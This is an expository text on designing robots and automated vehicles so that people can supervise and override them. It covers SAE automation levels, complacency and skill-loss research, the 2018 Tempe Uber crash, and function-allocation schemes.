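# Designing robots and automated vehicles so that people can supervise and override them

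## Who supervises robots and vehicles, and what they can do

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it act and intervenes when needed, but does not steer it continuously. Pilots using autopilot, power station operators and workers who tend industrial robots have done this for decades, and drivers of partly automated cars now do it on public roads. Supervisory control is a subject in human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) saw it as the discipline's third wave. The first wave dealt with displays and controls, and the second treated person and machine as one coupled system. In the third, a computer did the controlling while a person directed and oversaw it, and Sheridan and Hennessy called themselves and their colleagues neophytes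 at designing for this arrangement.

The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Supervision is difficult in both cases because the supervisor cannot be aware of everything the staff or machines do, and has to decide when to step in based on partial information.

### Four people and their controls

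A driver whose car has partial automation sees the road, the mirrors and a display of the functions that are on. The car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver can steer, brake or switch the system off at any moment, and must be ready to do so "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. No advance notice is guaranteed. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) describes a steering function whose camera fails. A message appears on the console just as the function switches itself off, and the driver must steer immediately. A driver who does nothing may travel many kilometres without harm, but if the car then fails to detect a hazard, nobody responds. Manufacturers may design such a car to brake to a halt when the driver stops showing signs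 of supervision, but the car is then responding to the driver's inactivity rather than to the hazard, and can brake too late.

The worker beside a robot arm sees the arm, the workpiece and a control panel. How long the worker has to intervene depends on how the designer arranged the job. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that moves to the next step only after its operator approves. The operator can also order a repeat, or take manual control after a fault. This operator has no deadline, because the robot waits for approval. A robot that runs through its cycle without approval keeps moving unless something stops it, and a person in its path has only as long as the arm's speed and distance allow. Industrial robots therefore also have safety functions that stop them without any human command.

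A remote assistant for robotaxis (driverless taxis) sits at a desk and sees what the vehicle transmits, with any delays and gaps the connection adds. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle advice or permission from a distance, for example to go round an obstacle, while it continues to drive itself. Remote driving is a different job, in which a person directly controls steering, braking and speed from a distance. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* lists separate definitions of the two among the changes of 2021. A robotaxi must be able to reach a safe stop unaided, so preventing a crash should never depend on how quickly the assistant responds. If no answer comes, the vehicle waits or stops, which delays its passengers and the traffic behind. A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, because the vehicle may act on it.

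Passengers in a driverless car can see the street through the windows and whatever the cabin screen shows. They choose the destination, which ISO and SAE classify as a strategic decision outside the driving task. They have no duty to respond and no deadline. If they do nothing, the trip continues, and if the car cannot continue, it stops by itself. The designer may deny passengers the driving controls, since a passenger who grabs the wheel can cause a crash. Passengers can still ask to stop or to speak to someone, if the fleet operator has provided for it.

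The driver has the best view and the fullest controls of any supervisor, but is guaranteed the least time to act, and the outcome is worst if the driver does nothing.

### Supervisory control and the forms of intervention

Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by measuring the effect of its actions through sensors and correcting its next action. A car that keeps its lane works this way. The broad sense also includes a computer that only turns a person's commands into detailed movements, or raw data into a display, without immediate feedback. Both can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer either way. But if a part shifts unexpectedly, a machine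 with feedback may correct for it, while one without feedback will carry on until somebody steps in.

The supervisor works in a repeating cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons reach the planning stage later still. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This matters when estimating how long a driver needs to respond, because the driver has to work out what is wrong before choosing between the brake and the wheel. None of the four people above performs the whole cycle. The passenger plans the trip and does little else. The remote assistant often joins after a problem has begun, without having watched it develop. Engineers and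 managers do much of the planning and learning, and they are far from the machine when it fails.

Policy documents and engineers often describe such arrangements with the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The second usually means that a person could intervene but need not. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that these phrases convey little about the control or oversight that actually takes place. The objection holds for the cases here, since a driver and a remote assistant could both pass for humans on the loop although one can turn the wheel and the other can only give permission. It is more exact to name the command:

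- Advising supplies information or permission while the machine keeps control. The rescue robot in *Hector UI* (2025), for instance, may ask its operator to confirm that an object it has detected is a victim.
- Vetoing blocks or reverses one action and leaves the rest of the automation running. Sheridan and Hennessy's example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.
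- Stopping ends the movement or the mission. The operator of the rescue robot can pause or stop it at any time, and has to halt it before changing the mission.
- Taking over means that the person now produces the control movements. *Embodied Supervision* (2024), a study of supervisors who feel the automation's commands through a moving handle, treats this as a suspension of the supervisory role. Someone in charge of ten robots who starts to drive one of them has, for that time, nine robots without a supervisor.
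- Restarting returns the machine to automatic work after a stop or a takeover. The bolting robot can go back to its last known safe state before it repeats a step. Without such a function the operator must find out where the tool, the part and any people are before letting the machine move again.

Override is the general word for any human action that replaces, changes or stops what the machine is doing.

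These commands require different amounts of knowledge. To give good advice, a person must understand the scene. To take over, they also need skill and a sense of how the machine is currently moving. To order a stop, they need only suspect a problem, provided that stopping is safe. Stopping a robot arm usually is, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not be, so designers cannot rely on a factory-style emergency stop button alone in a car.

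### The driving levels as human roles

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive), and publishes them jointly with the standards body ISO. The levels describe the role that a design assigns to the person, so a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. Each level applies to the function in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on another.

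At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but ISO and SAE describe its ability to detect and respond to objects and events as limited. The driver must therefore watch the road all the time, notice what the car has missed, and act without a prompt. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver also decides when to switch the system on, and the system must switch off immediately on request.

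At Level 3, conditional automation, the car performs the complete driving task, including detection and response, within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for). The person may look away but, as the fallback user, must be ready to resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. The system can continue driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, an assurance that drivers do not have under partial automation. The standard does not give an exact number of seconds. In one of its examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car slows down but keeps driving for several seconds so that the user can take over in an orderly way.

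A fallback user may ignore the traffic but must respond to plain signs that the vehicle has broken down. In another example, a tyre bursts and the user takes over after feeling the car handle badly. Someone asleep or wearing headphones in the back seat does not qualify as a fallback user.

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in what happens when a fallback user fails to respond. Some Level 3 cars can reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, in certain situations, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder. They cannot be relied on to do so everywhere in their operational design domain. A Level 3 car may also have a separate last-resort function that brings it to a controlled stop along its path, possibly in its own lane. At Level 4, high driving automation, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person. This allows driverless operation,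 in which the vehicle is empty or carries only people who are neither drivers nor fallback users. The standard does not require a Level 4 car to always stop out of the way, so an automatic stop may leave it in its lane of travel.

### Awareness, complacency, mode confusion and trust

Four terms from human factors research describe the state of mind that a supervisor needs, or lacks, at the moment of intervening.

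Situation awareness is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. A person can do one of these and fail at another. For example, a driver may see brake lights ahead without realizing that the lane is closed, or realize this without foreseeing that the car will not change lanes by itself.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. By this definition, a person can look away without being complacent. For example, a fallback user at Level 3 who reads a book is using the system as its makers intended.

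Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which automated function is active and what it will do. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf cite lorry drivers who used Level 2 functions as though they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. The danger is greater when one vehicle offers both levels, because the driver's duty changes with the level and the view of the road gives no sign of the change.

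*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation that leaves the person vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do; overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Overtrust can lead to misuse, where people rely on automation outside the conditions it was designed for. Distrust can lead to disuse, where they reject automation that works, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Well-calibrated trust is also specific. A driver may reasonably trust a car to keep its distance in a queue and not trust it at roadworks, but only if the car's behaviour and displays let the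 driver learn the difference.

### What human-centred design asks for

Human-centred design starts from what people can do reliably and shapes the machine and the job around it. Engineers often work in the opposite order, automating what they can and leaving the rest to the person, including the duty to catch the machine's errors. In *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, Merat and Louw (2020) describe how automation turns driving into monitoring, which people are not especially good at, and they ask designers to plan for human limits from the outset. Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system, does most of the driving but requires the driver to stay vigilant. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether one can reasonably expect this of an average driver and whether research on human performance supports the assumption, questions that a warning in the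 owner's manual does not answer.

Sheridan and Hennessy write that a competent supervisor needs the machine to provide all the information a particular decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form. They say it should also alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention and present possible courses of action or their likely results. Extra information can distract a remote assistant, for example, because each added video feed takes attention away from the others.

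The supervisor's job also needs to be designed, because whether a remote assistant answers in time depends on staffing, workload and training as much as on the software. Projects often neglect this. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on robots, automated vehicles and other autonomous technology from a British safety programme. It found that many assumed a technology was human-centred merely because it directly affected people. Only one, on software for ambulance calls, had used a method to study the whole work system, including the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings. One car project called its framework human-centred because it predicted how drivers would take over and involved users in the evaluation, but Preston and colleagues disagreed because it left out the wider system. The review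 shows that work on an algorithm alone is easily labelled human-centred. However, the count rests on the reviewers' own reading of the projects after the fact, and it does not show that the other 21 produced unsafe machines.

A designer first predicts how supervision will fail, because the likely failures limit what the person's job can include. The designer then divides tasks between person and machine, sets a rule for whose command wins when they disagree, and decides how to show what the machine detects, what it will do next and what it cannot do. After that, the designer works on particular jobs: keeping a driver attentive while the car steers, handing control back to a driver who has stopped watching, stopping and restarting an industrial robot, supervising many machines from a control room, and giving passengers and emergency crews ways to intervene. Finally, the designer tests the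 system with ordinary users and with failures they do not expect.

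## Predict how supervision will fail

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants and other process industries, gives the best-known account of why supervision fails. It argues that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for the person left in charge.

Some designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them every task that nobody knows how to automate. Those tasks are often rare and difficult, and no one planned them as a job. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

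Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. In Bainbridge's comparison, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. Yet takeovers usually happen when something is wrong, and the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

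People also lose quick recall of knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on skills their operators had gained from manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The operator also lacks what Bainbridge calls working storage, an up-to-date picture of the process made up of predictions and decisions about what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, so some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

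Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems for the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, the operator asked to check those decisions cannot do so in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

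Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training. "Ironies of Automation" draws on earlier studies and reasoning, not on a new experiment. It predicts that operators will stop checking the system, lose track of what it is doing, and lose the skill needed to take over. Each of these predictions needs separate evidence.

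### People stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation in two experiments. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of such an experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer normally caught and corrected them, but when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the computer was not fully reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

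For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of the 16 faults in every block. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth block, participants with varying reliability caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the detection rate of those with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. In the 1993 paper, the difference between the groups was substantial after about 20 minutes under automation.

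Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having something else to do. Among people whose computer's reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no significant difference to monitoring. This seems to contradict the common claim that better automation leads to worse monitoring, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) repeats on the basis of older vigilance research. But even the better computer missed two faults every ten minutes. A car that failed so often would be unusable, so the experiment does not show how well people monitor automation reliable enough for a car.

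A simple calculation shows how much road use differs from laboratory conditions. Suppose a driver covers 15,000 km a year at an average of 50 km/h, and failures needing the driver's intervention occur independently at a steady rate.

| | One failure per 100 km | One failure per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Failures met in a year | 150 | 0.15 |
| Average driving time between failures | 2 hours | 2,000 hours |
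| Average wait for a failure | 2 to 3 days | 6 years and 8 months |
| Chance of a year without any failure | practically none | 86% |

The driver of the less reliable car gets about three reminders a week that the system needs watching. Most drivers of the more reliable car get none all year, and each uneventful trip makes watching seem unnecessary. They also get almost no practice at intervening.

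Worse monitoring does not necessarily cause more accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver of the poorer car misses one failure in a hundred and the driver of the better car misses half. The first misses 1.5 failures a year and the second 0.075, so the better car is still 20 times safer by this measure. Making the automation fail a thousandth as often increases missed failures only if drivers become more than a thousand times as likely to miss each one. The danger is that the manufacturer will predict too few missed failures. If it expected drivers of the better car to keep catching 99% of failures, it would predict 150 missed failures a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars, but drivers who miss half would miss 7,500.

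### Drivers over a month

Field trials show what drivers do when no experimenter gives them a second task. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent volunteers cars for four weeks at a time, including a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

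*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a follow-up with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, only partly confirmed this pattern. It applied the same analysis to groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers, comparing the first two weeks with the last two. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their eyes and hands while using Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. Some did so more as the weeks passed, but others were more distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, with little change over the month. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) applies the 30% figure to all 29 drivers, but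 IIHS, which ran the study, reports it only for the third group.

Designers should therefore not count on a safe period while drivers are still new to the system. The size of the effect is less certain, because the groups were small and drivers choose when to switch the system on. They may choose easy roads, where they would be more willing to pick up a phone even when driving manually.

The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. They covered about 19,300 km with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. The Star reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. According to IIHS, many quickly learned the interval between reminders and fitted other activities into it. A nudge of the wheel satisfied the check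 without showing that the driver was looking at the road, much as Bainbridge's operators logged numbers without noticing them.

### They lose the picture

People can watch a process and still not understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave participants a navigation task with a computer adviser. Participants' control ranged from deciding alone, to choosing with the computer's advice, to leaving the decision to the computer. When the adviser failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the elements of the situation about as well as the others but understood less of what they meant. The loss was smaller where people had kept more control over the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to people passively receiving an answer instead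 of actively working on the problem.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor a task they no longer perform. Eye tracking alone will not detect it, because people who have lost awareness may still be looking in the right place.

An experiment in the 1992 report supports the same conclusion. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time and inserted small irregularities, such as a slow drift of the target. Participants reported 50% of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40% in gauge monitoring and only 25% in fuel management, the most complex of the three. They reported from memory at the end of a block, so the figures combine irregularities they failed to notice with ones they forgot, and a supervisor who has to explain a fault must both notice and remember it.

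*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people performed worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness was lower. The harm was most likely where the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In a car, this is roughly the difference between highlighting a cyclist and deciding how to pass. The analysis combined the experiments by whether their effects were statistically significant, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

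The arrangement that works best in normal operation is often the one that leaves the supervisor least prepared for a failure, so a designer who tests only normal operation will tend to favour it.

### They lose the skill

Skill takes much longer to decline than attention. In the same 1992 experiment, people who returned to manual control after ten minutes of automation performed about as well as before, even after four rounds. Short periods of automation evidently do no lasting harm to skill, but the experiment was too short to show the effects of years of automation.

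Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied people with much longer exposure, 16 airline pilots, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. Instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

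This corrects part of Bainbridge's argument, which gave equal prominence to the decay of manual control. The pilots in this group retained their manual skills better than their cognitive skills. But they had all learned to fly by hand, so the study doesn't resolve Bainbridge's worry about later generations. A driver who learns in a car that nearly always steers itself may never acquire the manual skill.

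Training that only rehearses the controls will miss operators' weaker abilities. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should also teach general strategies for diagnosing faults. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

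### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also defer to a machine they have just seen go wrong. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a mobile robot guide 26 participants, one at a time, to a room. It navigated poorly for half of them. The experimenters then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants did not know. All 26 followed it, although they could have left the way they had come in. In small follow-up tests with worse robot failures, the robot directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in.

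To override the robot, participants only had to walk out through a familiar door. A designer therefore cannot assume that people will override a robot merely because they can and have reason to. However, the study was limited to one building and few people, and participants may have assumed that nobody in a university experiment would lead them into real danger. A trained worker who uses the same robot every day might react differently. Unlike participants in the complacency experiments, these people were fully alert and looking at the robot, but they mistakenly trusted it.

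### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to monitor it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

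- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds the classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
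- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, because of false alarms. It gave the operator no alert.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, an alarm sounded and the system planned a gentle slowdown. Its design ruled out maximum braking that could only soften a collision and not prevent it.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator turned the wheel. The car was travelling at 63 km/h.

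The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. For 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash.

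She had completed a three-week training course and had driven the 18-km route 73 times in automated mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was about to disengage, and she took control within three seconds. But the company's safety plan also required her to notice, without an alert, hazards that the software had failed to recognise.

The company had removed other protections that might have made up for this. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research,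 a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver. The NTSB said that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of the job. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. When they did, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber had evidence that its operators used their phones while monitoring, but it still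 relied on a single operator as its main defence in an emergency.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

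The criminal case ended differently for Uber and the operator. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to another county, where Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In the same letter, Polk warned that the collision video probably did not accurately show what had happened, and asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. In September 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

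Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed where she had been looking. They said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. By any of these accounts, she was not watching the road. But if the lawyers were right, Uber's own messaging system was distracting her from monitoring the car, and a ban on private phones would not have solved the problem.

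### Is "complacency" a fair word?

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and it is sensible to look less often at something that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a miss does not prove complacency. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

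The objection weakens the classic experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues measured detections and reaction times, which do not show how often people looked at the gauges. They had also told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, so catching few failures could have been a reasonable response. But the instructions do not seem to explain the whole result. Averaged over the groups, the computer was equally reliable in the constant and varying conditions, yet participants in the varying condition caught more failures without doing significantly worse at the joystick task. Those in the constant condition apparently had spare attention that they did not use for the gauges, although nobody measured whether the extra vigilance was more tiring.

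The Tempe figures allow a more direct check, because the cameras recorded where the operator looked. Her last look away lasted about five seconds, while an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond to the hazard. Looks that long are too long on a city street where people may step into the road, however rarely the software fails. Long experience could still have made them seem harmless, since Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, some 900,000 km in all. She may have reasoned sensibly from what she had seen and still misjudged the risk. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also describes one of her long looks down as deliberate. The word "complacency" obscures the difference between starting a television programme shortly before driving onto public roads and gradually ceasing to pay attention, and the two call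 for different safeguards.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the discipline more broadly for tending to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people's ability to adapt. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who have to fill the gaps in written procedures. A supervisor whose attention shifts between things is using the same flexibility that makes a person worth having as a backup.

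A designer can predict where supervision will fail without deciding who is to blame. For each hazard that the machine may fail to recognise, the designer estimates how many seconds would be available for a person to notice it and act, and compares this with how long people look away after weeks of use. If people ordinarily look away for longer than the available time, the design cannot depend on them to catch the hazard.

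## Divide the tasks and decide whose command wins

Once a designer knows which hazards a supervisor is likely to miss, the next step is to settle what the person does and what the machine does. Engineers call this function allocation. In a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Their scale is separate from SAE's six driving levels. In shortened form:

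| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
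| 10 | Acts regardless of the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the machine does when a person doesn't answer. Suppose a robotaxi needs to cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and the remote assistant is busy with another vehicle. At level 5 the taxi waits, while at level 6 it crosses the line when the time for a reply runs out, although nobody has looked at the scene. Level 6 therefore suits only actions that would be acceptable without a human check.

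### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages and lets the designer choose a level of automation for each. The levels are separate because a single number cannot describe a machine that senses a great deal but does very little. The table applies the stages to a car changing lanes and a robot picking a part out of a bin.

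| Stage | Lane change | Robot pick |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras and radar scan the next lane | A camera records the parts in the bin |
| Analysing it | Software estimates how fast the car behind is closing | Software locates each part and estimates which grips will hold |
| Deciding | Move now, wait or stay in lane | Choose a part and a grip |
| Acting | Steer and adjust speed | Move the arm and close the gripper |

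A warning light in the door mirror automates only the first two stages of the lane change. In a second design, the driver decides to change lanes and operates the indicator, and the car then steers. In a third, the car chooses the moment and gives the driver five seconds to object. The second and third cars make the same movement, but the driver of the second has had a reason to look at the traffic. In the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, people coped worst with failures when the machine selected an action rather than only analysing information. If the driver is the backup, this favours leaving the decision with the driver.

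Approval at the third stage adds little protection if the person relies on the machine for the first two. If the radar misses a motorcycle, a driver who looks only at the dashboard will approve the lane change. The driver has to check the mirrors, and the design has to allow time for that before the car changes lanes.

Suppose a robot picks ten parts a minute. An operator who must approve every pick has six seconds for each and will probably start approving them by habit. If the operator reviews only the 1% of picks that the software rates as doubtful, one comes up about every ten minutes, which leaves time to study the image. This arrangement fails when the software rates a bad pick as reliable, so the operator or a separate sensor still has to check the parts after the pick.

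Parasuraman and his co-authors judge a design first by its effects on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. By these criteria, the robot can usually choose its own part, since a bad grip only means a dropped component, whereas a bad lane change can kill someone. The model is more useful for listing the design choices than for predicting how people will use the resulting system. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in real operating environments, agree with another researcher that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

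Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. He rejects the ten-level scale's assumption that more automation must mean less control, and plots the two on separate axes. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, previews it and can change the settings.

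In 1995, Sheridan had suspected the opposite, asking whether a system is human-centred to exactly the degree that it is not automatic (recounted in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). This objection does not apply to the camera, because the photographer and the software control different things. But a car's front wheels can point in only one direction at a time, so if the driver steers left while the software steers right, giving one more authority leaves the other with less. Shneiderman's framework can help a designer divide tasks to avoid many such conflicts, but the remaining ones need a rule for whose command wins.

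### Should designers avoid the middle levels?

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that designers should skip these levels. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a person keeps active control of a task until automation can do all of it with perfect reliability, and then the machine takes over completely. They consider automation that handles most situations the worst case, because people come to rely on it and are unprepared when it meets a situation it can't handle.

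The principle has exceptions. Young and Stanton accept automating small tasks that people perform without conscious thought or could not perform at all. One example is a car's stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. They object to automating part of a task that the driver consciously controls, such as following another car.

In the meantime, Young and Stanton would use the same sensors to inform the driver. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and adjusts the car's speed. They suggest that the system could instead display the distance or warn that the gap is closing, and leave the pedals to the driver. A simpler remedy, such as better brake lights on the car in front, might also work. If the sensor fails, the driver is already controlling the speed and doesn't have to take over. However, drivers must notice a warning and respond correctly,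 and some crashes happen because they do neither.

Young and Stanton acknowledge the serious objection that waiting for perfect automation could lead to avoidable deaths. By some modeling estimates, automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such estimates may not account for the harm done by poor supervision. This is a fair criticism of forecasts for partial automation, but it applies less to a driverless car that never hands control to its passengers. Such a car works only in certain areas and conditions, known as its operational design domain, so it fails the requirement to handle all situations. Within that domain, however, it avoids the problem that Young and Stanton want to prevent. The cliff-edge principle makes more sense if "the whole task" means a whole trip within set limits.

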